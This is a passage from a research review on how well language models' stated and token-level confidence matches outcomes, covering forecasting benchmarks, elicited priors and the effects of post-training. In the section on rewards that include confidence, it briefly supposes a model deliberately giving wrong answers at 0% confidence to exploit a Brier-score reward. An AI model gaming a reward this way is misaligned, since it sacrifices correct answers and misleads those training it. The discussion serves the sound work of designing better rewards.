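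Even combined forecasts aren't always hedged. When *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied the same √3 correction to another set of averages, the Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Those averages were either not hedged or hedged too slightly to need so large a correction.

Some forecasts lean towards one answer, and making them all more or less extreme cannot fix this. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), Platt scaling cut the ECE of Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts from 0.104 to 0.034 and raised accuracy from 79.9% to 82.7%. Multiplying log-odds by a positive number never moves a forecast across 50%, so the gain in accuracy must have come from b, the constant that Platt scaling adds to the log-odds. Part of the original error was therefore a lean towards one answer.

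Whether a system is over- or underconfident can also depend on where the questions come from. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that one system that uses search tended to be overconfident on ForecastBench questions from the prediction market Polymarket and underconfident on those based on time series from the database DBnomics. The paper proposes correcting this with a separate shift for each source, which suggests that "overconfident" may mean that the probabilities are too high, as it sometimes does elsewhere, rather than too extreme.

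An earlier benchmark can't settle the direction, because it compares models with a crowd and not with outcomes. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Introducing FORECAST*, collected 2,256 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Some ask whether an event will happen, some when it will happen, and others ask for a quantity. Yuan and colleagues tested small, older models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B, and took confidence from token probabilities. For yes-or-no questions, they scored it against a target calculated from the probability P that the crowd gave to the correct outcome:

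$$C = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\log_2(P/0.5)}}$$

If the crowd was certain and right, P is 1 and the target is 73%. A model that was also certain and right would lose points for being too confident. Yuan and colleagues found that the models' confidence matched these targets poorly and varied widely between models, but we can't tell from this whether the models were overconfident by the usual definition.

### Why equal scores don't mean equal calibration

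The best AI systems now score about as well as professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the combined forecast of ten Metaculus professionals beat that of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). The score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave the actual outcome, so the bots' probability was on average about 0.3% lower than the professionals', in relative terms. Individual professionals still took the top four places, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professional team by 12 points. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap between the professionals and the best bots was 20 points, or about 18%.

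Neither this score nor the Brier score measures calibration separately from knowledge. Suppose one forecaster answers 70% on many questions and is right 70% of the time. Another answers 90% and is right 75% of the time:

$$0^2 + 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21, \qquad (0.9-0.75)^2 + 0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.21$$

Their Brier scores are equal because the second forecaster's greater accuracy exactly offsets its 15 points of overconfidence. Someone who trusted the second forecaster's 90% and paid 85 cents each for contracts that pay a dollar if the forecast is right would lose an average of 10 cents per contract.

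A model can also be better calibrated than human forecasters but less accurate. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Claude Sonnet 4 had a lower ECE than the human forecasts after Platt scaling (0.034 against 0.055), but its Brier score was still about twice as bad (0.129 against 0.061). Platt scaling fixed most of the miscalibration but added no knowledge about the events, so the model's AUROC stayed at 0.723, against 0.958 for the humans.

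ForecastBench's results need the same caution. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, compares accuracy, and its human forecasts date from 2024. Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post, that the benchmark gives forecasters the market price on its market questions. By August 2026, 442 forecasters had scored worse than that price, and none had reliably beaten it. A system that copied the price would be as well calibrated as the market on those questions, whatever its own prior.

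### Few outcomes, and outcomes that move together

Forecasting studies have to wait for events, so they rarely have many outcomes. With 300 questions and 69% accuracy, the 95% interval for accuracy extends about 5 points either side. That assumes independent outcomes, but one election or market fall can decide many questions at once. If questions come in groups of m whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ, then n questions carry roughly as much information as

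$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. In groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3, 300 questions are worth about 81, and the interval widens to about 10 points either side.

Real question sets contain such groups. Alur and colleagues created 1,610 questions by asking about 322 markets on five dates each, so their set contains only 322 separate outcomes. Wang and colleagues asked all their questions as of a single day, and their questions about market prices used the closing price on 30 June as the threshold. A general rise in prices would therefore have affected many of the answers together.

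Different models can also make the same errors. On 28 of Wang and colleagues' questions, no model beat a constant forecast of 50%, with or without search. Forecasts published before one film's release all overestimated its opening box office, and search returned those same overestimates. Testing more models on the same questions can't average out an error that they all share. Researchers can avoid waiting for outcomes by testing whether a model's forecasts on related questions contradict one another.

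### Predicting which conjectures a model can prove

A model can also forecast its own success. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that combines geometry with differential equations. The model had to choose conjectures it thought it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, and state a probability for each before the main attempt. It then worked on them for about three weeks with web search, computation and parallel instances. A solution counted only if the proof checker Lean accepted it and the formal statement matched the original conjecture.

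The analysis excluded eight conjectures that already had solutions when the model gave its probabilities and five with faulty statements. The model's probabilities for the other 87 averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. The model solved nine, or 10.3%.

| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
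| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The ECE was 0.513 and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.250 for answering 50% every time. Moore and Healy would call this overestimation of one's own performance. The prior was centred too high, and this was a larger fault than excessive precision, since nearly half of the stated probabilities were close to 50%. A forecaster who gave every conjecture a 10% chance would have been more certain and far better calibrated.

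The probabilities were still useful for ranking, with an AUROC of 0.714 where guessing would give 0.5. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or more and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with limited computing time would do well to start with the highest-rated conjectures. But with only nine successes, the AUROC has a standard error of about 0.10. The successes were also not all independent, because one argument solved two related problems and another solved three.

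Khaitan and colleagues report that when the model's high estimates were wrong, it had often mistaken a plausible way of reducing a problem for a full proof. Its one 90% forecast was for a conjecture that it reduced to a set of inequalities it could not prove. The researchers didn't give every problem a fixed budget, so some failures may reflect how much effort each problem received.

The selection rule doesn't explain the overconfidence. The conjectures were chosen by the model's own forecasts, and a calibrated model would still solve about 62% of those it rated at 62%. Filtering an exam by wrong answers, by contrast, can make a calibrated model look overconfident. The rule does hide any underconfidence below 50%. If the model would have rated some conjectures at 20% and solved half of them, the list would not include them.

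## Estimates of quantities given as full distributions

A yes-or-no forecast gives a single probability, but a distribution over a quantity shows a prior's centre and spread separately. If a model gives a Normal distribution for the average weight of American adults with diabetes, the centre is its best estimate and the standard deviation is the stated uncertainty in that estimate. A statistician can also use the distribution directly as a prior in an analysis.

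When the quantity is an average, the spread of the distribution has to describe uncertainty about that average. Adults' weights differ by tens of kilograms, but someone who knows the subject can estimate the average to within a few. A model that treats the variation between individuals as uncertainty about the average will give far too wide a range.

### OpenEstimate

A fair test needs quantities with known answers that no model could have memorised. Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OpenEstimate*, computed 178 of them from three datasets: 74 from NHANES, a US government health survey, 61 from PitchBook, a database of company financing, and 43 from job listings on Glassdoor. Nineteen are averages over a whole dataset. The rest apply one to three randomly chosen filters, as in the average weight of adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have cholesterol above a certain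 level. Each filter had to shift the result by at least 5%. Few of these combinations are likely to have been published, though the researchers accept that some answers may have leaked into training data.

They tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o4-mini. At first they told the models which type of distribution to use. In a later version, for the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference, they let the models choose. The models always picked a Normal, a Beta or a lognormal, which is a skewed distribution for positive quantities such as company valuations.

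Renda and colleagues judged each prior against a small random sample from the same filtered group, such as five patients or five job listings. They started from a nearly flat prior, updated it on the sample, and checked whether the result was closer to the truth than the model's centre. They also combined the model's prior with the sample and compared that with the sample alone. The table gives the share of statistics on which o4-mini's prior won, by itself and in combination:

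| Sample size | Jobs: prior alone | Jobs: combined | Companies: prior alone | Companies: combined | Health: prior alone | Health: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% | 71% | 51% | 70% | 74% | 70% |
| 10 | 22% | 69% | 51% | 77% | 60% | 65% |
| 20 | 13% | 68% | 49% | 80% | 47% | 57% |
| 30 | 9% | 71% | 51% | 82% | 38% | 50% |

Renda and colleagues conclude that the priors are about as informative as five samples, but that figure averages over large differences. The health priors did as well as a sample of somewhere between 10 and 20 people, while the job priors did worse than a sample of five listings. The company priors did better than the samples half the time at every sample size, so the test can't show how many samples they are equivalent to. This may be because company funding is so uneven that thirty companies give hardly a better idea of the average than five.

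The results were more encouraging when the model's prior was combined with data. With five samples, adding the prior improved the estimate about 70% of the time in all three domains, and the first version of the study found much the same. With thirty samples, the two versions differ more. For jobs, the combined estimate was better 71% of the time in the later version but only 46% in the first, and for companies the figures were 82% and 57%. The benefit for companies also grows with the sample in the later version, which is odd because a prior should matter less as data accumulate. Part of the explanation may be that small samples usually miss the few companies with enormous funding, so their averages tend to be too low, and a prior that errs on the high side would correct them.

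A win rate measures how often the prior was closer, but not by how much. On average error, most models did no better than five samples and some did significantly worse, so their priors must have been far off when they were less accurate than the samples.

### Is the spread too narrow or too wide?

The abstract of the first version calls the priors "often inaccurate and overconfident". According to the later text, the priors were overconfident for companies and health but underconfident for jobs.

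Renda and colleagues tested coverage by measuring how many standard deviations from the centres of a model's priors it took to capture 80% of the true values. For calibrated Normal priors, the figure is 1.28. The best models needed between 1 and 2.5, depending on the domain, though the paper elsewhere gives a range of two to three. A model that needs 2.5 states a spread about half as wide as it should be (1.28/2.5 = 0.51). If its errors follow a Normal distribution, its 95% ranges contain only about 68% of the true values. A model that needs 1 standard deviation states a spread 28% too wide.

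Coverage falls short partly because the distributions are centred too high. For all the models, the truth fell in the lowest quarter of the distribution more than 25% of the time. For companies, it sometimes fell too often in the highest quarter as well, which a wrong centre alone would not produce. Widening the ranges would improve coverage in both cases but would not correct the tendency to overestimate.

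The later version measures calibration with CRPS, the score for whole distributions. Like the Brier score, CRPS also rewards accuracy, which can easily dominate the result. A calibrated Normal prior with standard deviation σ has an expected score of σ/√π, or about 0.56σ, where lower is better. Two perfectly calibrated priors with standard deviations of 2 and 10 would therefore average 1.1 and 5.6. A third prior, whose centre is typically off by 2 but whose stated standard deviation is only 1, would average 1.2. It is overconfident by a factor of two but still scores far better than the calibrated prior with a standard deviation of 10.

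Relative to five samples, o4-mini's CRPS was 2.42 for jobs, 1.17 for health and 1.01 for companies. Jobs scored worst, although the priors there showed no overconfidence in the coverage test, and companies scored best, although the priors there were overconfident. The published formula also averages the scores before dividing, so statistics with large values count for more than proportions between 0 and 1.

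Within a model's answers, wider distributions tended to go with larger errors on health questions, but not consistently on questions about jobs or companies.

Renda and colleagues tried to improve the priors of o4-mini and GPT-4o by changing the temperature or reasoning effort, the system prompt, and the way they asked for the distribution. In the later version of the paper, none of these changes made a meaningful difference. In the first version, however, the form of the question did affect calibration. GPT-4o was better calibrated when asked for percentiles, and o4-mini when asked directly for the distribution's parameters. In each case the better form produced wider distributions, as would be expected when priors are too narrow.

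### Ranges for Fermi questions

A Fermi question asks for a quantity that one can estimate by rough reasoning, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania (about 10 trillion). In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) built the FermiEval benchmark from 1,000 such questions, originally written for a school science competition. The answers are powers of ten, and the models gave ranges between two powers of ten. The commercial models tested were small, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

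On average, the models' 99% ranges contained the answer 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level barely raised coverage. GPT-4o-mini's coverage was 63% when the prompt asked for a 90% range, 59% for a 95% range and 64% for a 99% range. If a belief is normally distributed, its 99% range should be 57% wider than its 90% range, so these models seem to hardly adjust their ranges to the requested level.

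Epstein and colleagues also derived ranges from GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities. They asked the model for a single whole-number exponent and read the probability of each possible answer. They added exponents to the range, most probable first, until their combined probability reached the requested level, and took the range from the lowest to the highest. Coverage rose to 85%, 89% and 90%, so the distribution in the token probabilities was wider than the one the model stated. But the prompts also differed, since the one for stated ranges allowed some reasoning first. The token-based ranges were also worse at the 90% level on a score that penalises width as well as misses.

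To explain the flat coverage, Epstein and colleagues propose that a model has a reasonable distribution but sees only a slice of it on each attempt, as if through a tunnel. If the slice holds a share β of the probability, a range that should cover a share c of outcomes will cover only

$$\text{coverage} = c \times \beta$$

With β = 0.65, the predicted coverage is 59%, 62% and 64% for the three levels, close to GPT-4o-mini's results. But a model that gave the same range regardless of the requested level would fit about as well.

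The tunnel theory also implies a remedy. If the slice moves at random between attempts, a researcher can ask for a range many times and recover the full distribution from how the endpoints vary. This seems unlikely to work well, because Zou and Liu found that a model's errors on regression coefficients were nearly identical from one draw to the next. If the slice is similarly stable, repeated asking would reveal little of the rest of the distribution.

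Conformal prediction is a more dependable remedy. It uses questions with known answers to work out how much wider the ranges need to be, then widens every new range accordingly. This brought coverage close to the requested level for all the commercial models. Like temperature scaling, it corrects the output, not the prior, and it works only if the new questions resemble the ones with known answers.

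### Eleven models and three levels of effort

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (April 2026), Hobor, Brcic and colleagues asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, 400 questions about personality traits, health and jobs. The models answered each question with an estimate and a 95% range. These ranges contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. Larger and newer models did no better on coverage overall, although size did matter within a family. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 43%, while the small Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 10%.

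The researchers ran nine of the models at several levels of reasoning effort. Across all nine, more effort made the ranges significantly wider relative to the estimates, but it had no significant effect on coverage or on the overall fit to the true values. The comparison is not entirely fair, because models left different numbers of questions unanswered at each level:

| | Median error, low effort | Median error, high effort | Unanswered, low effort | Unanswered, high effort |
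|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16% | 21% | 22% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24% | 23% | 2% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 6% | 24% | 89% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71% | 37% | 17% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% | 91% | 25% | 25% |

At low effort, DeepSeek-Reasoner usually ran out of tokens before answering, and the few questions it did answer were probably easier, which may be why it seems to get worse with more effort. The two Claude models answered about the same number of questions at both effort levels, and effort made no difference to their accuracy. GPT-5.2 improved with more effort, mostly between low and medium.

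Hobor and colleagues also corrected the ranges with conformal prediction and report that they had to expand them by a factor of two to five. But their formula adds two to five times the full width of the original range on each side of the estimate, which makes the new range four to ten times as wide. This larger expansion fits the coverage better, since with Normal errors even 44% coverage would mean that a 95% range is 3.4 times too narrow.

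These priors look far more overconfident than those in OpenEstimate, although the models are newer and two of the data sources are the same. The wording of the questions may explain some of the gap. OpenEstimate told models to express their own uncertainty about the population figure. Hobor and colleagues asked for "a 95% confidence interval", which in a survey report normally means sampling error. For a survey of several thousand people, that is a percentage point or two either side, regardless of how uncertain the model is about the result. A model that gave a range for sampling error would have misinterpreted the question, and the narrowness of that range would be weak evidence about its prior.

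The centres of the distributions were also inaccurate, and on health questions they tended to be too low. For percentages in the NHANES data, the models' median estimate was 18%, while the median true value was 40%. The models beat a constant guess of 50% almost every time when the true figure was under 20%, but only 58% of the time when it was over 50%. A general tendency to guess low would produce this pattern even if the models knew little about which conditions are common.

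### Claimed and actual worth in data points

A prior's confidence and its accuracy can both be measured on the same scale, as a number of data points. In *Had enough of experts?* (2024, published in *Stat* in 2025), Selby, Iwashita and colleagues measured both in older models.

The strength of a Beta prior on a proportion is a+b, the number of observations the prior is equivalent to. Selby and colleagues asked language models for priors on 25 proportions in fields such as healthcare and marketing. GPT models consistently gave stronger priors than Llama models, and the small Mistral 7B occasionally set a to 1,000 or more. Strength varied more between models than between subjects, so it depended more on the model than on how much is known about the subject.

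To measure how useful the priors were, the researchers asked for December temperatures and rainfall in 25 cities and compared the answers with weather records. They counted how many observations a simple statistical model needed before it predicted the weather better than the prior did. In many cases it needed only two, the minimum for calculating a standard deviation, so the prior held almost no useful information. Priors for large cities did slightly better, perhaps because large cities appear more often in training text.

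For the average of a quantity, the two figures have simple formulas. If individuals vary with standard deviation s, and the prior has standard deviation τ and a centre that is off by δ, then

$$n_{\text{claimed}} = \frac{s^2}{\tau^2}, \qquad n_{\text{worth}} = \frac{s^2}{\delta^2}$$

The amount of data a prior implies is the sample size whose standard error equals the prior's stated spread. The amount it is worth is the sample size whose standard error equals the prior's actual error. Sample size varies with the inverse square of standard error, so a prior whose spread is half what it should be implies four times as much data as it is worth. In OpenEstimate, the company priors were on average more confident but less accurate than estimates from five samples, so they implied more than five data points but were worth fewer.

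Selby and colleagues also compared the models' priors with those of six psychologists whom other researchers had interviewed about typical results in their fields. For effect sizes (the difference between two groups, measured in standard deviations), most models centred their priors between 0.2 and 0.25, while GPT-4 centred its prior around 0.5. For correlations, the models' priors had little in common with the experts'. GPT-4's prior was a symmetric hump, while other models put most of the probability near the two ends of the scale, which is implausible for correlations in psychology. Telling a model to play an expert in a particular subfield made no noticeable difference. The experts also disagreed with one another, and nobody knows the right distribution, so the comparison shows how far the models differ from the experts but not who is better calibrated.

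### Why a mediocre prior can still help

An estimate from a small sample has no bias, but it varies a lot from one sample to the next. A prior pulls the estimate towards a fixed value, which reduces the variation but adds bias if that value is wrong. With little data, the reduction in variation can easily outweigh the bias.

Suppose cholesterol varies between people with a standard deviation of 40 mg/dL, and a model's prior for the average is off by 15. By the formula above, that prior is worth about seven people. If its stated standard deviation is 10, it claims to be worth 16 people, and if it is 5, it claims 64. The table shows the typical error of the final estimate in mg/dL:

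| People sampled | Sample alone | With prior, standard deviation 10 | With prior, standard deviation 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.9 | 12.2 | 14.0 |
| 30 | 7.3 | 7.1 | 10.5 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 6.3 |

With five people, even the badly overconfident prior helps. With thirty, it does considerable harm, while the milder one still helps slightly. Zou and Liu give the general condition for this simple case: the prior improves on n observations alone as long as

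$$n\,(\delta^2 - 2\tau^2) \le s^2$$

If the prior's centre is off by less than about 1.4 times the stated standard deviation, the left side is never positive, so the prior helps at every sample size. Otherwise it helps only up to a certain sample size, which is 64 people for the first prior and 9 for the second. Overconfidence therefore lowers the sample size at which a prior stops helping.

The benefit also fades in real analyses as data accumulate. *AutoElicit* (2024) reports that priors combined from many rewordings of a prompt improved predictions when few labelled examples were available, including on private medical records that models could not have memorised. Zou and Liu tested priors on 1,434 New York home sales recorded after the models' training data ended. With 20 sales to learn from, the prior cut prediction error by 5.8% compared with the best standard method. The gain was 2.2%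 with 50 sales and had vanished by 100.

That comparison is tougher than OpenEstimate's because the standard methods also use priors, centred on zero, with their strength estimated from the data. On 18 further problems with 20 observations each, the model's choice of centre for the prior clearly improved predictions on six, by 2% to 7%, and made them worse on four, by 9% to 57%. Two of those four used artificial data whose descriptions didn't match how the data were generated.

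Zou and Liu trace much of the error in the centres to the models' tendency to report how the outcome moves with a feature by itself, whereas a regression coefficient measures the feature's effect with the other features held fixed. Larger homes also have more bathrooms, for example, so an estimate based on size alone includes some of the effect of bathrooms. In problems built from formulas in physics and economics, a model got the direction of every relevant effect right and gave irrelevant features zero, but its magnitudes were inaccurate.

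In medicine, a useful prior could reduce the number of patients a trial needs. Arai, Selby and colleagues (2025), in *How many patients could we save with LLM priors?*, tested this using data on side effects in 468 men with prostate cancer at 125 sites. They report that predictions using a prior from Llama 3.3 and 80% of the training data were at least as good as predictions using a prior from earlier research and all of the training data, which in this trial means about 65 fewer patients. But they had used the same trial to pick the best of twelve combinations of model, prompt and temperature, which favours the chosen prior. They also write that every LLM prior beat the established one, but in their results five did better, one tied and six did worse, and the differences are small compared with the variation between test runs.

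An analyst can limit the harm from a bad prior without knowing in advance that it is bad. Zou and Liu's safest method mixes the model's prior with a vague one and gives more weight to whichever fits the data better. On the outside problems, its error was never more than 7.5% above that of the better prior. A rule that either used the model's prior in full or rejected it was up to 13.9% worse than the better prior, because it accepted some harmful priors.

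## Comparisons across training stages and inside the network

Mixing a bad prior with a vague one limits the harm, but it doesn't show what made the prior bad. Pretraining produces a base model that predicts text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. Researchers can look for the cause by measuring confidence before and after post-training. They can also check whether the network's internal activity contains better information about the model's reliability than its stated confidence does.

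### Why predicting text rewards calibration

Pretraining penalizes the network on each token using the log score. Because that score is proper, the network does best when the probability it gives each continuation matches how often that continuation occurs.

Suppose a base model gives its favourite answer 70% on a group of questions where the training text has that answer only 60% of the time. If all other answers count as one, its average penalty is 0.696. Lowering the 70% to 60% cuts the penalty to 0.673. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn this into a general argument. Take the set A of outputs to which the model gives more than some threshold probability, multiply their probabilities by s, and renormalise. At s = 1, the slope of the average penalty L is

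$$\frac{dL}{ds} = \hat{p}(A) - p(A)$$

Here p̂(A) is the total probability the model gives to the set, and p(A) is the set's share of the training text. The slope equals the calibration gap, so if there is a gap, a small adjustment would lower the penalty. A network flexible enough to make that adjustment should end up with a small gap.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend this argument from one threshold to every level of confidence and to whole answers, treating "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same. They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense if and only if no remapping of its confidence would lower the penalty. They assume, plausibly, that pretraining finds all the easy improvements. They expect calibration only when the model can estimate, before writing anything, how likely it is to give each answer, because it has to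 start adjusting its confidence at the first token.

The argument implies that a model will be calibrated to its training text, which may contain errors. Even with error-free text, a calibrated base model will make mistakes. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The right prior for a birthday the model doesn't know is spread over the whole year, but a reply has to name one date.

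### Why rewards push probabilities to extremes

Post-training often begins by training the model on example conversations, with the same text-prediction task and penalty as before. Later stages reward whole replies instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from people's ratings. For mathematics and code, it often comes from an automatic check of whether the answer is right.

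Suppose answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has 40%. A model that writes A with probability q earns an average reward of

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

The expected reward is highest at q = 1, when the model writes A every time, even though A is wrong 40% of the time. Training therefore raises both the token probability of A and the agreement among repeated samples. Training on ratings has the same effect if raters usually prefer one reply to another. But a right-or-wrong reward doesn't depend on any percentage the model writes, so this argument doesn't show how stated confidence will change.

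Early results fit the argument. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On questions with lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated, and calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. An RLHF version looked badly miscalibrated, but dividing its logits by 2.5 largely fixed this on three different sets of questions. Training had apparently multiplied the log-odds by about 2.5, which would turn a probability of 70% into 89%. In a similar comparison from OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but the version after reinforcement learning was not.

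Calibration still depended on the question format. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced one option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration fell. When they asked a base model, without giving examples, whether its own answer was true, its probabilities mostly stayed close to 50%.

### Predicting strangers' incomes

Exam questions have definite answers, so a very knowledgeable model can be calibrated even if it is nearly certain of every answer. In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) used a task where nobody could be certain. They gave 17 models ten facts about a person from US Census survey data, such as age, sex and place of birth, and asked whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. They read the token probabilities of the two lettered answers and averaged them over both orders of the options.

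Base models gave probabilities bunched around 50%, while post-trained ones often gave values near 0% or 100%. The base version of Llama 3 70B was underconfident by 7 points on average, and the post-trained version was overconfident by 22. Both had an AUROC of 0.86, so post-training added confidence without improving discrimination. Given only two facts about each person, the post-trained version of Mixtral 8x7B still gave far more extreme probabilities than the base version.

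Cruz and colleagues then asked for the probability as a number. The table gives the ECE of each pair of models on the income task.

| | Lettered options: base | Lettered options: post-trained | Number: base | Number: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Yi 34B | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
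| Llama 3 8B | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

With lettered options, post-training raised the error in six of the eight pairs. Asking for a number reduced the error of nearly every post-trained model. The error of GPT-4o mini, which has no public base version, fell from 0.24 to 0.05. The base models were now more overconfident than the post-trained models, which were roughly neutral. Cruz and colleagues conclude that post-training generally improves the calibration of numeric answers, but on this task it did so in only four of the eight pairs.

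Some of this error comes from priors centred in the wrong place, not from probabilities being too extreme. The post-trained Gemma models put almost everyone above $50,000 and were right 37% of the time.

The argument from text prediction applies to text like the training data, which contains few Census records rewritten as quizzes, so the base models' underconfidence does not necessarily contradict it. The prompts also had no worked examples, and without them Kadavath and colleagues' base model stayed near 50% when judging its own answers. A prompt without examples may leave unclear what kind of text the model is continuing, which would flatten the model's probabilities regardless of what it learned about incomes.

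### Which stage of post-training does the damage

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with five examples in every prompt. They sampled 50 answers to each trivia or mathematics question and measured confidence by how much the answers agreed. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. Post-trained models were typically overconfident.

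They also compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version trained further on example conversations were fairly well calibrated. A third version, made by training the second on preferences between pairs of replies, was much less well calibrated. This supports the idea that switching from the log penalty to a preference-based objective worsens calibration, though the evidence comes from a single line of models.

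Step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration, as the theory predicts, because a model that has to work out an answer can't predict it beforehand. Base models that reasoned through mathematics problems became underconfident. On school-level problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples was well below 100% because many samples reached wrong answers.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracks the effect of right-or-wrong rewards during training. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems improved Qwen3-8B's accuracy but worsened its calibration. The model's average confidence rose from about 88% to above 98%, and the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so it became almost equally sure of everything.

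### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues also blame how benchmarks are scored. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this scoring. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty, so developers who want high scores have a reason to train models to guess.

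Their remedy is to print a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deduct t/(1−t) points for each mistake. An answer with a chance p of being right then has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when p is above t. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The paper gives 2 points for 75%, which doesn't match its own formula.) *Nature* published a version in May 2026 under a more pointed title, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

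This is a better explanation of why models answer when they should abstain than of why they state overconfident percentages. A model could guess on every question, write "30% confident" beside each guess, and lose nothing under the usual grading, which rewards neither accurate percentages nor inflated ones.

### Rewards that include confidence

If the reward causes the problem, a different reward might fix it. The obvious candidate is the Brier score, but by itself it has a loophole. A model could deliberately give a wrong answer, state 0% confidence, and receive a perfect score. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a method that rewards correctness and calibration together. With z equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c the stated confidence, the Brier version is

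$$R = z - (c-z)^2$$

For an answer with probability p of being right and stated confidence c, the average reward is p² − (c − p)². This is highest when c = p, where it equals p². Since p² increases with p, a model no longer benefits from giving wrong answers on purpose.

Not every proper score works here. With the log score instead of the Brier score, a deliberate error at 0% confidence gets 0, while an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right gets 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. An honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right would get a lower average reward than a deliberate error.

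Rewards can also bias a model's confidence in either direction. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares a range of rewards, some favouring overconfidence and others underconfidence, and reports that the trained models tend to show the bias their reward favours. Miscalibration after post-training therefore depends partly on the developer's choice of reward.

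A good reward may still fail if the model rarely states low confidence to begin with. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three open models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their replies to mathematics problems. They call this distribution of stated percentages the "confidence prior", which describes how a model tends to report confidence rather than its prior about any particular claim. When they trained Qwen3-8B with the reward above, its ECE fell but its discrimination didn't improve, and its stated confidence moved from some high numbers to others. On a harder set of problems its success rate was 39.1% lower than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

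This is because reinforcement learning uses only the replies the model produces during training. Suppose the right confidence is 30%, but the model writes 95% in 99 replies out of 100 and 30% in the other. By Wang and colleagues' formula, the push towards 30% is about 25 times weaker than if the model wrote each number half the time.

Their remedy is a round of ordinary fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 replies to each question and give each reply a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the reply's own score, which is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. If 60% of replies are right, the right ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%, which average out to 60%. They then balance the examples so that low targets appear as often as high ones. Across 16 benchmarks and five reinforcement learning methods, this reduced calibration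 error and improved discrimination while keeping accuracy about the same. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* found that earlier methods improved calibration but lowered accuracy, and these results suggest that the trade-off is avoidable.

### Probes and steering

As a network processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers. Researchers fit the weights to predict something they can check, such as whether the model will answer correctly. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far the activations lie along it.

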